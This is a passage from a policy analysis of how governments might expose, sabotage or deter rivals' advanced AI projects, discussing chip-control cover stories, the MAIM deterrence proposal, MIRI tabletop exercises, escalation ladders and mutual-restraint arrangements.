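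The cover story works only if observers don't take public pressure as a sign of sabotage. Suppose they believe there is an 80 percent chance that a government that denounces a project and imposes controls will also sabotage it. If the project then fails, they will be 88 percent sure of sabotage, slightly surer than if the government had done nothing in public. With these figures, the controls stop providing cover once observers' initial estimate passes about 76 percent.

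Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would increase suspicion that the government exposing a project had also sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain in advance that they will sabotage dangerous projects, and a government that has done so would struggle to blame chip controls when a rival's data center fails. They respond to the problem of attribution by arguing that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. That is true of the target, but a government worried about blame from allies or voters would have to choose between announcing its threat and being able to deny the sabotage.

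A cover story also has to match the timing of the setbacks. Chip controls might explain a project that slows down over a year, but not computers that burn out overnight. A story that satisfies legislators may still not fool the target's engineers, who have the damaged equipment.

A successful cover story could help a leader at home. Voters who expected a response would see the controls, see the project fail, and credit the leader. The government would have met their expectations without a strike, but it would have misled them about how it had done so.

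Exposure could also lead a target to blame the discloser for an accident. Large training runs are complicated, and hardware and software can fail without sabotage. A government that has just heard a foreign president denounce its project might treat the next serious fault as an attack and retaliate. The MIRI critique describes tabletop exercises, in which its author took part, where the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both sides but did not stop them, and the rivalry remained stable, though the critique cautions that the sample is small. If real governments behaved similarly, publicity could destabilize the rivalry by letting the public on each side demand retaliation.

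### Ways to limit the commitment

The case for warning a rival privately before exposing its project applies to AI too, but time may be short. A government that finds a data center under construction has time for months of quiet talks, but it may not if it finds recursive self-improvement already under way. The warning would also reveal that the government had a source. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, so a government that has broken into one may be reluctant to give the lab a reason to tighten its security.

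A government that exposes a rival's project could announce a limited response at the same time, as President Biden did over Ukraine. For example, it might say that it will end all chip sales to the rival if the rival refuses inspection by a certain date. Voters could then judge the government by that promise rather than by their own idea of what the danger requires. But the target would also know the penalty for continuing and might decide to accept it. MIRI doubts that even delaying a project by sabotage would deter a government that expected to gain world dominance. For a country that makes its own chips, losing access to foreign ones would be a milder penalty than sabotage.

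To control the wording, the government would have to decide on its response before briefing legislators. In 1979 the Carter administration told Senator Church about the Soviet brigade in Cuba before it had decided on a response, and he publicly made a demand that the administration could not meet.

A government that exposes a rival's project could also respond in small steps. MIRI, though critical of MAIM, accepts that an escalation ladder gives the rival chances to back down and lets the government show its determination gradually. Publicity makes it harder for the government to stop escalating, because each step that fails gives critics a reason to demand the next one, and voters who cannot see covert steps may think the government has done nothing. The government would commit itself to less by announcing only the first step and promising to review the results than by publishing the whole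 ladder.

The target is more likely to stop if it can do so without appearing to surrender. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. After an exposure, the two governments could announce the same limit on automated research, so that the target would be joining an agreement instead of obeying a demand. The discloser would then have to limit its own work, which it might not be willing to do. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a narrower arrangement in which leading states and companies use watermarks, separate hardware or other standards to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. A target could comply by moving a project to the civilian side and letting others verify that it is civilian.

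A government can also reduce the harm it fears from the project. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict during the race to advanced AI. Suppose that better defenses reduced the damage from a rival's project from 10 to 5 in the worked example. The loss from using force would still be 14 and the loss from breaking an explicit threat would still be 8, so the total loss from backing down after such a threat would fall from 18 to 13. The discloser would no longer be locked in, because it would lose less by backing down than by using force. But a target that knew about the defenses would have less reason to believe the threat.
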